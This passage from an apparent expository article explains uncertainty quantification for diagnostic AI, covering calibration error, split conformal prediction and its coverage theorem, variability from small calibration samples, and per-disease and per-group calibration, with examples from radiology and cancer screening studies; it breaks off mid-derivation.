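# Uncertainty in diagnostic AI: coverage guarantees and test evidence in regulated medicine

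## How a diagnostic AI can say that it is unsure

A diagnostic AI is software that takes data about a patient, such as an X-ray or a heart trace, and returns one or more possible diagnoses. Developers build most of these systems by fitting a machine learning model to many past cases with established diagnoses. The model then computes a score for each possible diagnosis in a new patient. All such models make errors, so a clinician acting on an output needs some indication of how likely it is to be wrong for that patient. The methods that provide this indication are called uncertainty quantification.

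Chest X-rays give a simple example. Pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung, can look very much like a pulmonary infiltrate, which is pus or blood inside the lung. MIT EECS's *Making AI models more trustworthy for high-stakes settings*, a news item from the electrical engineering and computer science department of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opens with this pair. Suppose a model has computed its scores for one such film. Its designers can present the result in four ways (the percentages here are invented):

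| Form of output | What the clinician receives |
|---|---|
| Single label | Pleural effusion |
| Probability | Pleural effusion 55%, infiltrate 38%, other findings 7% |
| Prediction set | Pleural effusion or infiltrate |
| Deferral | No diagnosis; a radiologist should read the film |

All four can come from the same scores. The single label leaves out how close the runner-up was, which the percentages show if they are right.

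### Sensitivity, specificity and calibrated probability

Doctors usually judge a yes-or-no test by its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it clears. Lowering the score at which the software flags a patient raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses software that would report normal chest X-rays with no human reader. It cites studies that reached sensitivities above 99% with thresholds suited to that use, but specificities of only 28% to 67%. At 28% specificity, 72 of every 100 normal X-rays would still go to a radiologist.

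Neither share measures calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the patients to whom it assigns an 80% probability of disease have the disease.

An imaginary model reads 200 X-rays for effusion, assigning a probability of 90% to 100 of them and 10% to the rest. Further examination finds effusion in 70 patients in the 90% group and 10 in the 10% group. The 10% figure is calibrated, but the 90% figure is 20 points too high, which researchers call overconfidence. If the clinic treats anything above 50% as positive, sensitivity is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, and specificity is 90 out of 120, or 75%. Changing every 90% to 70% would make the probabilities calibrated without changing sensitivity or specificity, because every patient would stay on the same side of the 50% line. A model can also be calibrated but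 useless for telling one patient from another, as this one would be if it assigned all 200 patients 40%, the overall rate of effusion in the group.

The expected calibration error is a common summary of the mismatch. Researchers sort the cases into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of cases in its bin. For the imaginary model, this gives 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

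Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, measured this error in six large language models. They had each model answer 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties, and then rate its certainty from 0 to 100. The error ranged from 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o, and the makers of both have since released newer models. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy, with 90.4% of answers correct, but fifth in calibration. The average error also varied threefold between specialties, from 0.041 for dermatology to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, so a figure that combines all specialties can hide poor calibration in one of them.

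Calibration error averages the gaps between stated confidence and accuracy in both directions, so an underconfident model that states 60% and is right 70% of the time has an error of 0.10. Boie and colleagues therefore go too far when they interpret an error of 0.10 as confidently wrong advice in at least one decision in ten. *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review of September 2026, found that only a minority of studies measured calibration in medical language models at all.

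### Prediction sets and coverage

A prediction set replaces the percentages with a list of diagnoses. Its coverage is the share of patients whose list contains the correct one. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn any model's scores into such sets, together with a theorem that coverage reaches a level chosen in advance if certain assumptions hold. For a new patient with data X, true diagnosis Y and prediction set C(X), this coverage guarantee is

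P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the error rate that the designer will tolerate, 0.10 for 90% coverage.

The method needs a calibration sample, which consists of labelled cases that the developers keep out of training and use to compute the threshold for including a diagnosis in the set. A test sample is a further batch, separate from both the training and calibration cases, on which the developers run the finished system and count its successes and failures. A calibration sample is different from a calibrated probability, which is a percentage that matches observed frequency. A model with badly calibrated percentages can still produce sets with the guaranteed coverage. However, *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a review of work on signals such as heart and brain traces, points out that when the scores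 are poor, the sets keep their coverage by including many diagnoses.

*Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a probabilistic guarantee that the set contains the correct diagnosis. MIT EECS overstates this in its description of the work, which says the correct diagnosis is guaranteed to be in the set. At 90% coverage, up to one patient in ten may receive a set without the right diagnosis, and nothing in the set identifies those patients.

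Higher coverage makes lists longer. In experiments by Shanmugam and colleagues on everyday photographs in 1,000 categories, a standard conformal method gave lists averaging about 2.5 categories at 90% coverage, 5.6 at 95% and 38 at 99%. The lists were also unstable. At 99% coverage, flipping a photograph left to right changed the length of its list in 75% of cases. These photographs were not medical, but a list of 38 diagnoses would be of little use in a clinic.

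### Ambiguous data and missing knowledge

A model can be uncertain about the X-ray for two reasons. The first is that the film may not contain the answer, because fluid and infiltrate have cast the same shadow and no reader, human or machine, could tell them apart from this image. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and by de Jong and colleagues' definition it remains even with unlimited training data. It calls for another examination, such as an ultrasound scan. The second reason is that the answer is in the film but the model has not learned to find it, perhaps because its training data included few such patients or came from other scanners. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data, a better model or an experienced radiologist can reduce, so it calls for a second reader.

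Current software cannot support that division of labour, attractive as it is. De Jong and colleagues report that estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty tend to rise and fall together, and that strong ambiguity in the data can hide missing knowledge. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that widely used methods overstate ambiguity and understate ignorance when the model has a bias that they fail to account for. This is the worse direction of error for a clinician, because a film may then appear inherently unclear when a colleague could have read it. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, object to the scheme itself, because each of its two terms refers to several distinct mathematical quantities in the literature. They would rather start from the decision and the loss from a wrong choice.

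Most clinical systems do not try to separate uncertainty due to ambiguous data from uncertainty due to the model's limits, and combine both into one confidence score, according to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, a May 2026 paper. A prediction set such as "effusion or infiltrate" does not separate them either, because the film may be ambiguous or the model may not have learned enough to distinguish the two findings.

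### The argument for "I don't know"

In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) argued that medical models should be able to answer "I don't know", and papers from 2026 still cite them for this. They started from physicians' practice of asking a colleague about an unusual case. They observed that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no mechanism for abstaining. They compared a prediction without an uncertainty estimate to a hurricane forecast that shows a single point of landfall and no cone of other likely tracks, which would leave officials little to plan with.

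Kompa and colleagues give an example of uncertainty that a single percentage cannot express. They trained 1,000 versions of a simple statistical model of heart disease, each on a random resample of the same patient records, and compared the predicted risks for two patients. The average risks were fairly close, at 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation across versions was 7.6 percentage points for the first patient and 15.3 for the second. The second patient's prediction depends heavily on which records happened to be in the training data, so they would seek more information about that patient before any clinical decision.

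A model that abstains in their sense can still show its output on the screen. The "I don't know" is meant to prompt a human to take a second look or order further tests.

Boie and colleagues describe a formal rule for when diagnostic software should abstain. It assigns a penalty of 0 to a correct answer, 1 to a wrong answer, and some amount c between 0 and 1 to abstaining. If the leading diagnosis has probability p of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the software should abstain whenever p is below 1 − c. With c at 0.2, it should answer only when p is at least 80%. The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. The imaginary effusion model gives a probability of 90% for a group in which 70% have the disease, so it answers when it should abstain. Boie and colleagues also point out that abstention withholds some answers that would have been correct, and that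 no single threshold suits every use.

The argument is weakest on unfamiliar patients. Kompa and colleagues expect a properly calibrated model to report high uncertainty when a new hospital's data fall outside the range of its training data, but calibration does not ensure this because it holds only on average over a given population. A model can be calibrated at one hospital and still assign 95% probability to a wrong diagnosis on a film from a scanner not represented in its training data. Kompa and colleagues themselves note that conformal prediction is not generally robust to such changes.

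Five years later, the same complaint is still being made. *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology*, from February 2026, states that most current models cannot abstain. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review from July 2026, describes most modern systems as returning a label or a probability with no information on its reliability. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) report the same complaint from a radiologist at a university hospital in Liège, who told them, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." They interviewed only 11 physicians, so the remark illustrates the complaint but does not show how common it is.

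Leibig and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a design in which software classifies the mammograms it can classify with confidence and refers the others to a radiologist. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, then studied a product of this kind in the German screening programme. The software computes a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and compares it with two thresholds, which the developers had set using separate past data. It tagged 56.7% of 461,818 examinations as normal, marked 1.5% as highly suspicious, and gave no prediction for the remaining 42% or so. Radiologists remained responsible for reading every examination, and they found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations tagged normal.

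### What a theorem and a test are each about

A developer who claims that 90% of a system's prediction sets contain the right diagnosis can support that claim with a theorem or a count of cases.

The theorem applies to any model, however good or bad, if the threshold is set from a calibration sample in the prescribed way. The chance that the next patient's set contains the correct diagnosis is then at least the chosen level, provided that the calibration cases and the new patient are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. This chance is an average over patients. Kompa and colleagues compare it to the average five-year survival rate for a cancer, as opposed to a forecast for one person with that cancer. The theorem does not establish that the sets are short enough to use or that exchangeability holds in a given hospital.

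A test result describes how one fixed version of a system performed on a particular set of cases. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, published in March 2026, reports a test of version 1.2 of Google's mammography system on 115,973 mammograms from five services of Britain's National Health Service, with 39 months of follow-up. The system's sensitivity was 0.541, against 0.437 for the first human reader, and its specificity was 0.943, against 0.952. These figures hold for those mammograms without any assumption about exchangeability. Extending them to other women requires a statistical margin for chance and a judgement that the new women and their scanners resemble those in the test. When the researchers then ran the system on 9,266 cases at 12 sites, without influencing care, the data had shifted enough that the threshold needed recalibration.

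Tests can also measure outcomes that coverage theorems don't address, such as how many cancers radiologists find when they use a system. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. This estimate applies to radiologists and software working together in one country's programme. Because the radiologists chose when to use the software, it also depends on a statistical correction for their choices.

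A developer can support a coverage claim with both a proof and a test. The proof can show that coverage is at least 90% for future patients, provided they are exchangeable with the calibration cases. The test might find the right diagnosis in 912 of 1,000 prediction sets. That count describes only the 1,000 patients tested, but it is correct for them whether or not exchangeability holds.

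## What the coverage theorem proves

The coverage theorem applies to a short procedure, and its proof needs little more than counting. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces conformal prediction to a 1998 paper by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik. The original form, full conformal prediction, requires retraining the model for every candidate diagnosis of every new patient, which is impractical for a large neural network. In 2002 Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced split conformal prediction, which needs only one trained model and a separate calibration sample. It is the most widely used version, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021).

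### From scores to a prediction set

Split conformal prediction has four steps:

1. The developers train a model on one set of labelled cases.
2. They run it on n further cases, the calibration sample, and give each case a score that is high when the model did badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis.
3. They sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
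4. For a new patient, the software computes the score that each possible diagnosis would have if it were the true one. It returns every diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose a hospital has 19 calibration cases and wants 90% coverage, so α is 0.1. Then k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the threshold is the 18th smallest score, say 0.75. The model gives a new patient probabilities of 0.62 for effusion, 0.30 for infiltrate and 0.08 for other findings, which correspond to scores of 0.38, 0.70 and 0.92. The first two are below 0.75, so the prediction set is "effusion or infiltrate".

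With this score, the rule lists every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 25%. If the model gives effusion 90%, the set is a singleton, meaning it contains one diagnosis. An awkward property of this score is that the set can be empty, as happens when the model spreads its probability evenly over five diagnoses and each gets 20%.

The theorem also holds for a score that adds up the probabilities of a diagnosis and of everything the model ranks above it, which gives 0.62, 0.92 and 1.00 for the same patient. Angelopoulos and Bates report that the simpler score produces the smallest sets on average but tends to cover too few patients in difficult subgroups and too many in easy ones.

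### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the new patient are exchangeable. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a fixed list of patients are too, although they are not independent, because no patient can be drawn twice. If the hospital changes its scanner after calibration, the new patient differs systematically from the calibration cases and the proof no longer applies.

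Adding the new patient's score for the true diagnosis to the 19 calibration scores gives 20 scores. Nobody can compute the new score until the diagnosis is known, but it has some value. The developers fixed the model before they looked at any of the 20 cases, so the 20 scores are exchangeable as well. If no two scores are equal, the new one is equally likely to occupy any of the 20 places from lowest to highest. The prediction set contains the true diagnosis if the new score is no higher than the 18th smallest calibration score, which happens when the new score is among the lowest 18 of the 20. The probability of this is 18/20, or 90%.

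For any n and α that allow a threshold, the same argument gives a probability of k/(n+1). Because k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, and rounding adds less than one whole position,

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

The n+1 in the formula for k allows for the new patient. With 10 calibration cases, the plain 90th percentile is the ninth smallest score, and using it would give coverage of 9/11, or about 82%. The formula gives position ⌈9.9⌉ = 10, the largest score, and coverage of 10/11, or about 91%.

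The formula also sets a minimum sample size. The rank (n+1)(1−α) cannot exceed n, the number of scores in the sample, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. This requires at least 9 cases for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With fewer cases, the procedure reaches 100% coverage by listing every diagnosis for every patient, which is uninformative.

The lower bound still holds when scores are tied, but the upper bound may not. The imaginary effusion model from the account of calibrated probability gave 200 films only two probabilities, 90% and 10%. If those films are the calibration sample, 160 have a score of 0.1 and 40 have a score of 0.9. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the 181st smallest score, which is 0.9, so every set contains both "effusion" and "no effusion" and coverage is 100%. Angelopoulos and Bates note that developers can break ties by adding a little random noise to the scores.

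The theorem holds for any model, so reporting coverage alone does not show that the model has learned anything. Even if the model's scores were random, a system with nine possible diagnoses would reach 90% coverage by listing about eight of them for every patient.

The proof depends on keeping the calibration cases out of training. A model usually fits its training cases better than new ones, so scores from training cases, and the threshold computed from them, would be too low. An exercise in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues describes a subtler mistake, in which a developer has two trained models, keeps the one with the smaller error on the calibration sample, and then computes the threshold from the same sample. The guarantee no longer holds, even if the patients are exchangeable, because the choice favours a model that happened to do well on those cases.

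### What the probability averages over

The 90% in the worked example is the probability before anyone has drawn the 19 calibration cases. It averages over the calibration set as well as over the new patient's data and diagnosis (*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, 2026). If a great many hospitals each drew their own 19 cases, set their own threshold and then diagnosed one patient, 90% of the prediction sets would contain the right diagnosis.

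A hospital draws one sample and may use the resulting threshold for thousands of patients. The threshold's coverage over those patients is then fixed but unknown to the hospital, and may be above or below 90%.

With 10 calibration scores, the threshold is the largest of them. Coverage is under 85% only if this threshold lies within the lowest 85% of scores in the whole patient population, which requires all 10 calibration scores to lie there. Each has a probability of 0.85 of doing so. If the cases are independent, the probability that all 10 do, and that coverage is therefore under 85%, is 0.85 to the power of 10, or about 20%.

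The general result comes from *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012). Each calibration score is replaced by the share of patients in the population whose score is no higher. If no scores tie, these shares behave like n numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, whatever the model and the disease. The hospital's coverage is the k-th smallest share, which follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution. Its mean is k/(n+1), the same figure as in the proof. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) concludes that the standard guarantee controls only this mean, while the lower tail of the distribution determines how often an unlucky calibration sample leaves a hospital with low coverage.

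The following figures come from the Beta distribution for a target of 90%:

| Calibration cases (n) | Position used (k) | Average coverage | Chance that coverage is under 85% | Coverage that 95% of samples reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90.9% | 20% | 74% |
| 19 | 18 | 90.0% | 20% | 77% |
| 50 | 46 | 90.2% | 11% | 83% |
| 99 | 90 | 90.0% | 6% | 85% |
| 200 | 181 | 90.0% | 1.5% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 90.0% | below 0.001% | 88% |

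Going from 10 cases to 19 does not reduce the chance of coverage falling under 85%, because with 10 cases the threshold is rounded up to the largest score, which raises coverage. After that, the spread in coverage narrows slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of n. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, since coverage then usually falls between 88% and 92%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) finds that the spread becomes so wide in small samples that the standard bounds are little help in predicting the coverage a user will get. It proposes a modified threshold.

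The Beta distribution result requires a stronger assumption than the original theorem. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove it for independent draws from one population and point out that exchangeability alone does not ensure that coverage settles near its target as the sample grows.

### One calibration, many patients

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that this matters in medicine. Medical researchers often point out that the guarantee holds for a calibration sample of any size. Kladny and colleagues accept the mathematics but object that this reading assumes a fresh calibration sample before each round of use. Because expert labels are scarce, a hospital is likely to calibrate once, or rarely, and then apply the same threshold to every patient.

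They demonstrated the problem on microscope images of stained colon tissue, which a model sorted into nine tissue types, two of them associated with colorectal cancer. They trained the model on 10,000 images and divided the rest into two parts. They drew many separate calibration samples of 10 to 200 images from one part, then used the other to measure the coverage each sample produced, against a target of 90%.

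Average coverage exceeded 90% at each of the three calibration sample sizes with reported results, as the theorem requires. With samples of 10, however, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage under 85%. This shortfall reportedly disappears with samples of 200.

These results are close to what the Beta distribution predicts without any images, which is 20% at a sample size of 10 and 1.5% at 200. The experiment therefore confirms known arithmetic, and the results would probably have been similar for another organ or model. It is useful because it shows the size of the problem in a favourable setting. All the images came from one collection, so chance in the calibration draw was enough to produce the low coverage without any change of patients or equipment.

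The averaged guarantee still has some practical meaning. If 100 hospitals each calibrated the same product on 10 local cases, average coverage across the hospitals would be about 91%, though about 20 of them would have coverage below 85% without knowing it. The averaged guarantee would be the same if the manufacturer calibrated once and shipped one threshold to all 100, but an unlucky calibration sample would then affect every patient.

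In *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification* (September 2026), Lin, Hu and colleagues make the kind of claim that Kladny and colleagues have in mind. They studied coronary artery disease using records of 297 patients and concluded that their method gives reliable uncertainty estimates, especially in small samples. They set aside 60 patients for testing and repeatedly split the rest into a calibration set of about 60 and a training set. By the Beta distribution, a single calibration on 60 patients has about a one in ten chance of giving coverage under 85%.

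Lin and colleagues repeated the split 15 times and combined the 15 sets for each patient by majority vote. The combined sets contained the right answer for 58 of the 60 test patients (96.7%). When they kept only the answers that appeared in all 15 sets, coverage fell to 52 of 60 (86.7%), below the 90% target. The proof covers one split, and taking the overlap of several sets can only remove answers. Repeated splitting makes the result depend less on one random division, but it reuses the same 237 patients and so adds no new calibration cases.

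A test on 60 patients can't determine the true coverage either. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that coverage measured on a finite test sample has a wider spread than the Beta distribution, because the test sample adds random variation to that from the calibration sample. With 60 calibration patients, the standard deviation is 3.8 percentage points for true coverage and 5.4 points for coverage measured on 60 test patients, so an observed 96.7% is compatible with a true figure of 90%.

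### A guarantee for the sample in hand

A hospital that calibrates once can use a different guarantee, also due to Vovk, which has two levels of probability. For a tolerated error rate α̃ somewhat larger than α, and n independent calibration cases,

P(coverage of the fixed system ≥ 1 − α̃) ≥ 1 − δ.

The outer probability is over draws of the calibration sample. The chance δ of an unlucky draw is the probability of at most ⌊α(n+1) − 1⌋ successes in n trials that each succeed with probability α̃, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With n = 10, α = 0.1 and α̃ = 0.15, this limit is zero successes, so δ is 0.85¹⁰, the same 20% as before.

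Kladny and colleagues regard this guarantee as the relevant one for clinics but object that it becomes informative only with very large samples. That objection is fair for 10 cases, where a hospital that wants 95% confidence can claim only 74% coverage. With 200 cases it can claim about 86%, which some clinics might accept. Vovk shows that the binomial formula is exact when scores do not tie, so a better proof could not raise these figures. The low figures reflect actual variation in coverage between small samples.

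A hospital can get 90% coverage with 95% confidence by choosing a higher threshold. With 1,000 calibration cases, it would take the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st, which raises average coverage to 91.5% and makes the sets slightly longer. This guarantee requires at least 29 cases, compared with 9 for the averaged guarantee, because with n cases even the largest calibration score is a high enough threshold only if 0.9 to the power of n is at most 0.05. With 29 cases, average coverage is 29/30, or about 97%, and the sets are longer still. Kladny and colleagues exempt some related methods, including risk-controlling prediction sets, from their criticism.

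This second guarantee depends on the split between training and calibration. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that full conformal prediction, which uses all the data for both purposes, lacks this guarantee in general. For typical continuous data, they construct a score with which, at α = 0.1 and a large sample, close to one training set in ten produces prediction sets that never contain the right answer for future patients. The average guarantee still holds because coverage is high enough with the other training sets. The score was constructed for the proof, but it shows that no fixed-sample guarantee can hold for all scores.

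### Coverage of the sets and accuracy of the model

Neither guarantee estimates how often the model's leading diagnosis is right. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) identifies a similar confusion in recent work on the safety of automatic control systems, where engineers had used Vovk's fixed-sample guarantee to certify a low probability of failure.

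Their counterexample uses only two calibration cases and is easy to restate for diagnosis. The score is 0 for the model's leading diagnosis and 1 for every other, and the threshold is the smaller of the two calibration scores. If the model was right on at least one of the two cases, the threshold is 0 and the software always returns only its leading diagnosis. If it was wrong on both, the threshold is 1 and the software always lists every possible diagnosis.

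Suppose the leading diagnosis is wrong for 30% of patients. In 9% of draws, the model is wrong on both calibration cases, so the software lists every diagnosis and coverage is 100%. In the other 91%, coverage is only 70%. For these settings, Vovk's formula guarantees coverage of 80% or more in at least 4% of draws. This holds, but only because of the draws in which the software lists every diagnosis. A developer who sees one right and one wrong case, and gets software that returns single diagnoses, therefore can't infer from the guarantee whether the model's error rate is below 20%.

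Coppola and Mazo recommend answering that question with an ordinary binomial confidence interval computed from the number of errors in a sample. They also found that one of the control papers used levels chosen after the calibration data had been examined, although the theorem requires the developer to choose them beforehand.

Vovk notes, however, that his guarantee has nearly the same formula as the standard bound on a system's error rate from a test sample of n cases. In a test, the developer keeps the system fixed and counts its errors. In conformal prediction, the developer decides in advance how many calibration cases may lie above the threshold, then adjusts the threshold to get that number.

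## Stronger guarantees: by disease, by patient group, by type of error and for free text

A large calibration sample can bring a hospital's marginal coverage, the average over all its patients, close to 90%, but coverage of a single disease may be far lower. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) describes hypothetical software that reads CT scans of the head and lists only common and fairly harmless findings, such as "normal" and "concussion", and never a bleed inside the skull. If 50 of every 1,000 patients have a bleed and the software covers 900 of the other 950, its marginal coverage is 90% even though its coverage of patients with a bleed is zero.

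Split conformal prediction allows this because it applies one threshold to every diagnosis. A model trained on few bleeds tends to give them low probabilities even when they are present, so these cases get high scores. They are too few to raise the threshold much, and most can end up among the 10% of cases the method may miss.

### Coverage of rare diseases in practice

Ding and colleagues measured the effect on 50,000 everyday photographs. The prediction sets included the correct label for 89.8% of all the photographs, against a target of 90%, but for only 50.8% of the water jugs, compared with 99.2% of the flamingos.

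The gap can be wider when there are only two classes and one is rare. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) reports results for 315 combinations of dataset and model, using 15 datasets from several fields. At a target of 90%, average coverage of the rarer class was 30.5%. If 5% of patients have a disease, software can reach 90% coverage overall by returning "healthy" for nearly everyone.

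*Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports a model with overall coverage of 80.33%, against a target of 80%, on a dataset named OSCC, the usual abbreviation for a cancer of the mouth. The model covered only 58.82% of a minority class, and a second model covered 44.12%. These percentages match 20 and 15 out of 34 images, so they probably rest on very few cases, but even 20 out of 34 is too low to be due to chance if true coverage were 80%. After data augmentation, coverage of the class rose to 69.05% and 76.19%, still below the target.

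Coverage can also fall short for the more dangerous disease. In the skin images of *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), overall coverage met the guarantee, but coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for every other class, including melanoma. For this reason, *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* reports coverage separately for each grade of eye damage from diabetes.

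An average error rate can hide differences between groups of patients as well as between diseases. Vovk gives the example of a system with an advertised error rate of 5% that errs for 10% of men and no women, and remarks that both men and women could object to the figure.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every patient

A patient would like the 90% to hold for people exactly like them. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, point out that a doctor whose forecasts have 95% marginal coverage could be wrong about every patient under 25. If those patients were 4% of the total, 99% coverage of the others would be enough to hide it. Individual coverage would rule this out by requiring, for every possible set of patient data x,

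P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α.

In 2012, Vovk adapted a lemma by Lei and Wasserman to prove that no informative method can guarantee this without assumptions about the population. A method that did so for every possible population would have to include each diagnosis, with probability at least 1 − α, in the set of almost any patient whose exact data never recur. With nine possible diagnoses and α at 0.1, such a patient's set would contain at least 8.1 diagnoses on average. For a numerical forecast, such as a change in blood pressure, the expected length of the interval would be infinite. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues states the result for outcomes of any kind.

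This is because a finite sample can't rule out a small group of unusual patients. Suppose the software leaves a rare infection out of the set for a certain X-ray. Suppose also that a second population is identical to the first, except that one patient in a million has an X-ray almost indistinguishable from this one, and all of these patients have the infection. A sample of 1,000 labelled cases has only about a 0.1% chance of including any of them. The software therefore almost always receives the same data in both populations, so it will list the infection for that X-ray about equally often in each.

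Individual coverage in the second population requires the set to include the infection with at least 90% probability. The probability must then be at least 89.9% in the first population too, even though nobody there with such a film has the infection. Making the pocket smaller brings this figure as close to 90% as desired. The same argument applies to every diagnosis, so the software has to list nearly all of them.

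A method can satisfy the requirement while ignoring the patient, by listing all nine diagnoses for a random 90% of patients and none for the other 10%. Its average of 8.1 diagnoses equals Vovk's lower bound, so no method with the same guarantee can average fewer diagnoses when every patient's data are unique, as X-rays are. The bound doesn't apply to data that many patients share. If the software knew only each patient's sex, for example, it could calibrate separately on men and women.

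Barber and colleagues considered a weaker aim: 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A developer can achieve this by raising marginal coverage to 99.5%, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. However, Barber and colleagues proved that, for numerical forecasts, no method can achieve this aim with substantially shorter intervals than this approach gives. The approach is likely to produce long lists as well, since those in the photograph experiments by Shanmugam and colleagues already averaged 38 categories at 99% coverage.

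These results depend on protecting every conceivable group, including collections of unrelated patients nobody would think to name. They also do not assume smoothness, the property that patients with similar data have similar risks, or anything like it. With that assumption, some methods approach individual coverage as the sample grows. Without such an assumption, it is wrong to call conformal prediction personalised. Jessica Hullman complains in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* that some medical authors do this.

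### Calibration for each disease

Developers can guarantee coverage for each disease by computing a separate threshold from the calibration cases with that disease. The software does not need to know the patient's disease beforehand. It compares the score for "bleed" with the bleed threshold and the score for "concussion" with the concussion threshold, then lists every diagnosis that passes. A new patient with a bleed is exchangeable with the calibration patients who had one, so the counting proof works within each disease and gives

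P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y) ≥ 1 − α for every disease y.

This resembles a guaranteed sensitivity, because at least 90% of patients with a bleed receive a set that includes it. Vovk notes that the error rate can differ between categories, so a developer could accept an error rate of 1% for bleeds and 10% for concussions. The guarantee does not limit how many healthy patients also receive a set that includes "bleed".

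In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support*, using a separate threshold for each class raised average coverage of the rarer class from 30.5% to 92.2%. However, each disease then needs at least 1/α − 1 cases, or 19 for 95% coverage. A disease with fewer cases appears in every patient's prediction set. If one patient in 1,000 has the disease, a hospital that labels patients as they arrive needs to label about 19,000 to collect 19 cases.

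Coverage varies widely when the calibration sample is small, and when diseases are calibrated separately, this applies to each one. Ding and colleagues calculate that a disease calibrated on 10 cases with a 90% target has a 10.7% chance of coverage below 80%. If a hospital calibrated 50 diseases this way, about five would probably fall below 80%.

Their remedy is to pool diseases that the model finds similarly difficult:

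1. The developers use part of the calibration sample to describe each disease by the spread of its scores, for example the levels below which 50%, 60% and up to 90% of them lie.
2. A clustering algorithm groups diseases with similar spreads.
3. The developers compute one threshold for each cluster from the rest of the sample.

The guarantee then holds for each cluster, but only approximately for each disease within it, depending on how similar the diseases' scores are. On four collections of photographs with 100 to 1,000 categories, clustering usually gave better coverage by category and more useful set sizes than either a single overall threshold or a separate threshold for each category. Clustering does little for the rarest diseases, because those with too few cases to cluster still get the overall threshold, whose uneven coverage across diseases was the original problem.

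### Calibration for groups of patients

The same approach, called Mondrian conformal prediction, works for patient groups, with one threshold for women and another for men. Each group gets the full guarantee, provided that no patient belongs to two groups. A developer who wants the guarantee to cover sex, skin tone and disease together has to calibrate every combination separately, which *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* describes as impractical for rare conditions. Seven diagnoses, two sexes and three skin tones make 42 combinations. At 95% coverage, each combination needs at least 19 cases, however rare it is, so the total is at least 798.

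Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, found a way to protect overlapping groups. They start from a restatement of individual coverage. Let the error be 1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α), which is α when the set contains the right diagnosis and α − 1 when it does not. Coverage is exactly 1 − α for every patient if this error averages zero under every possible weighting of patients:

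E[ f(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α)) ] = 0 for every function f.

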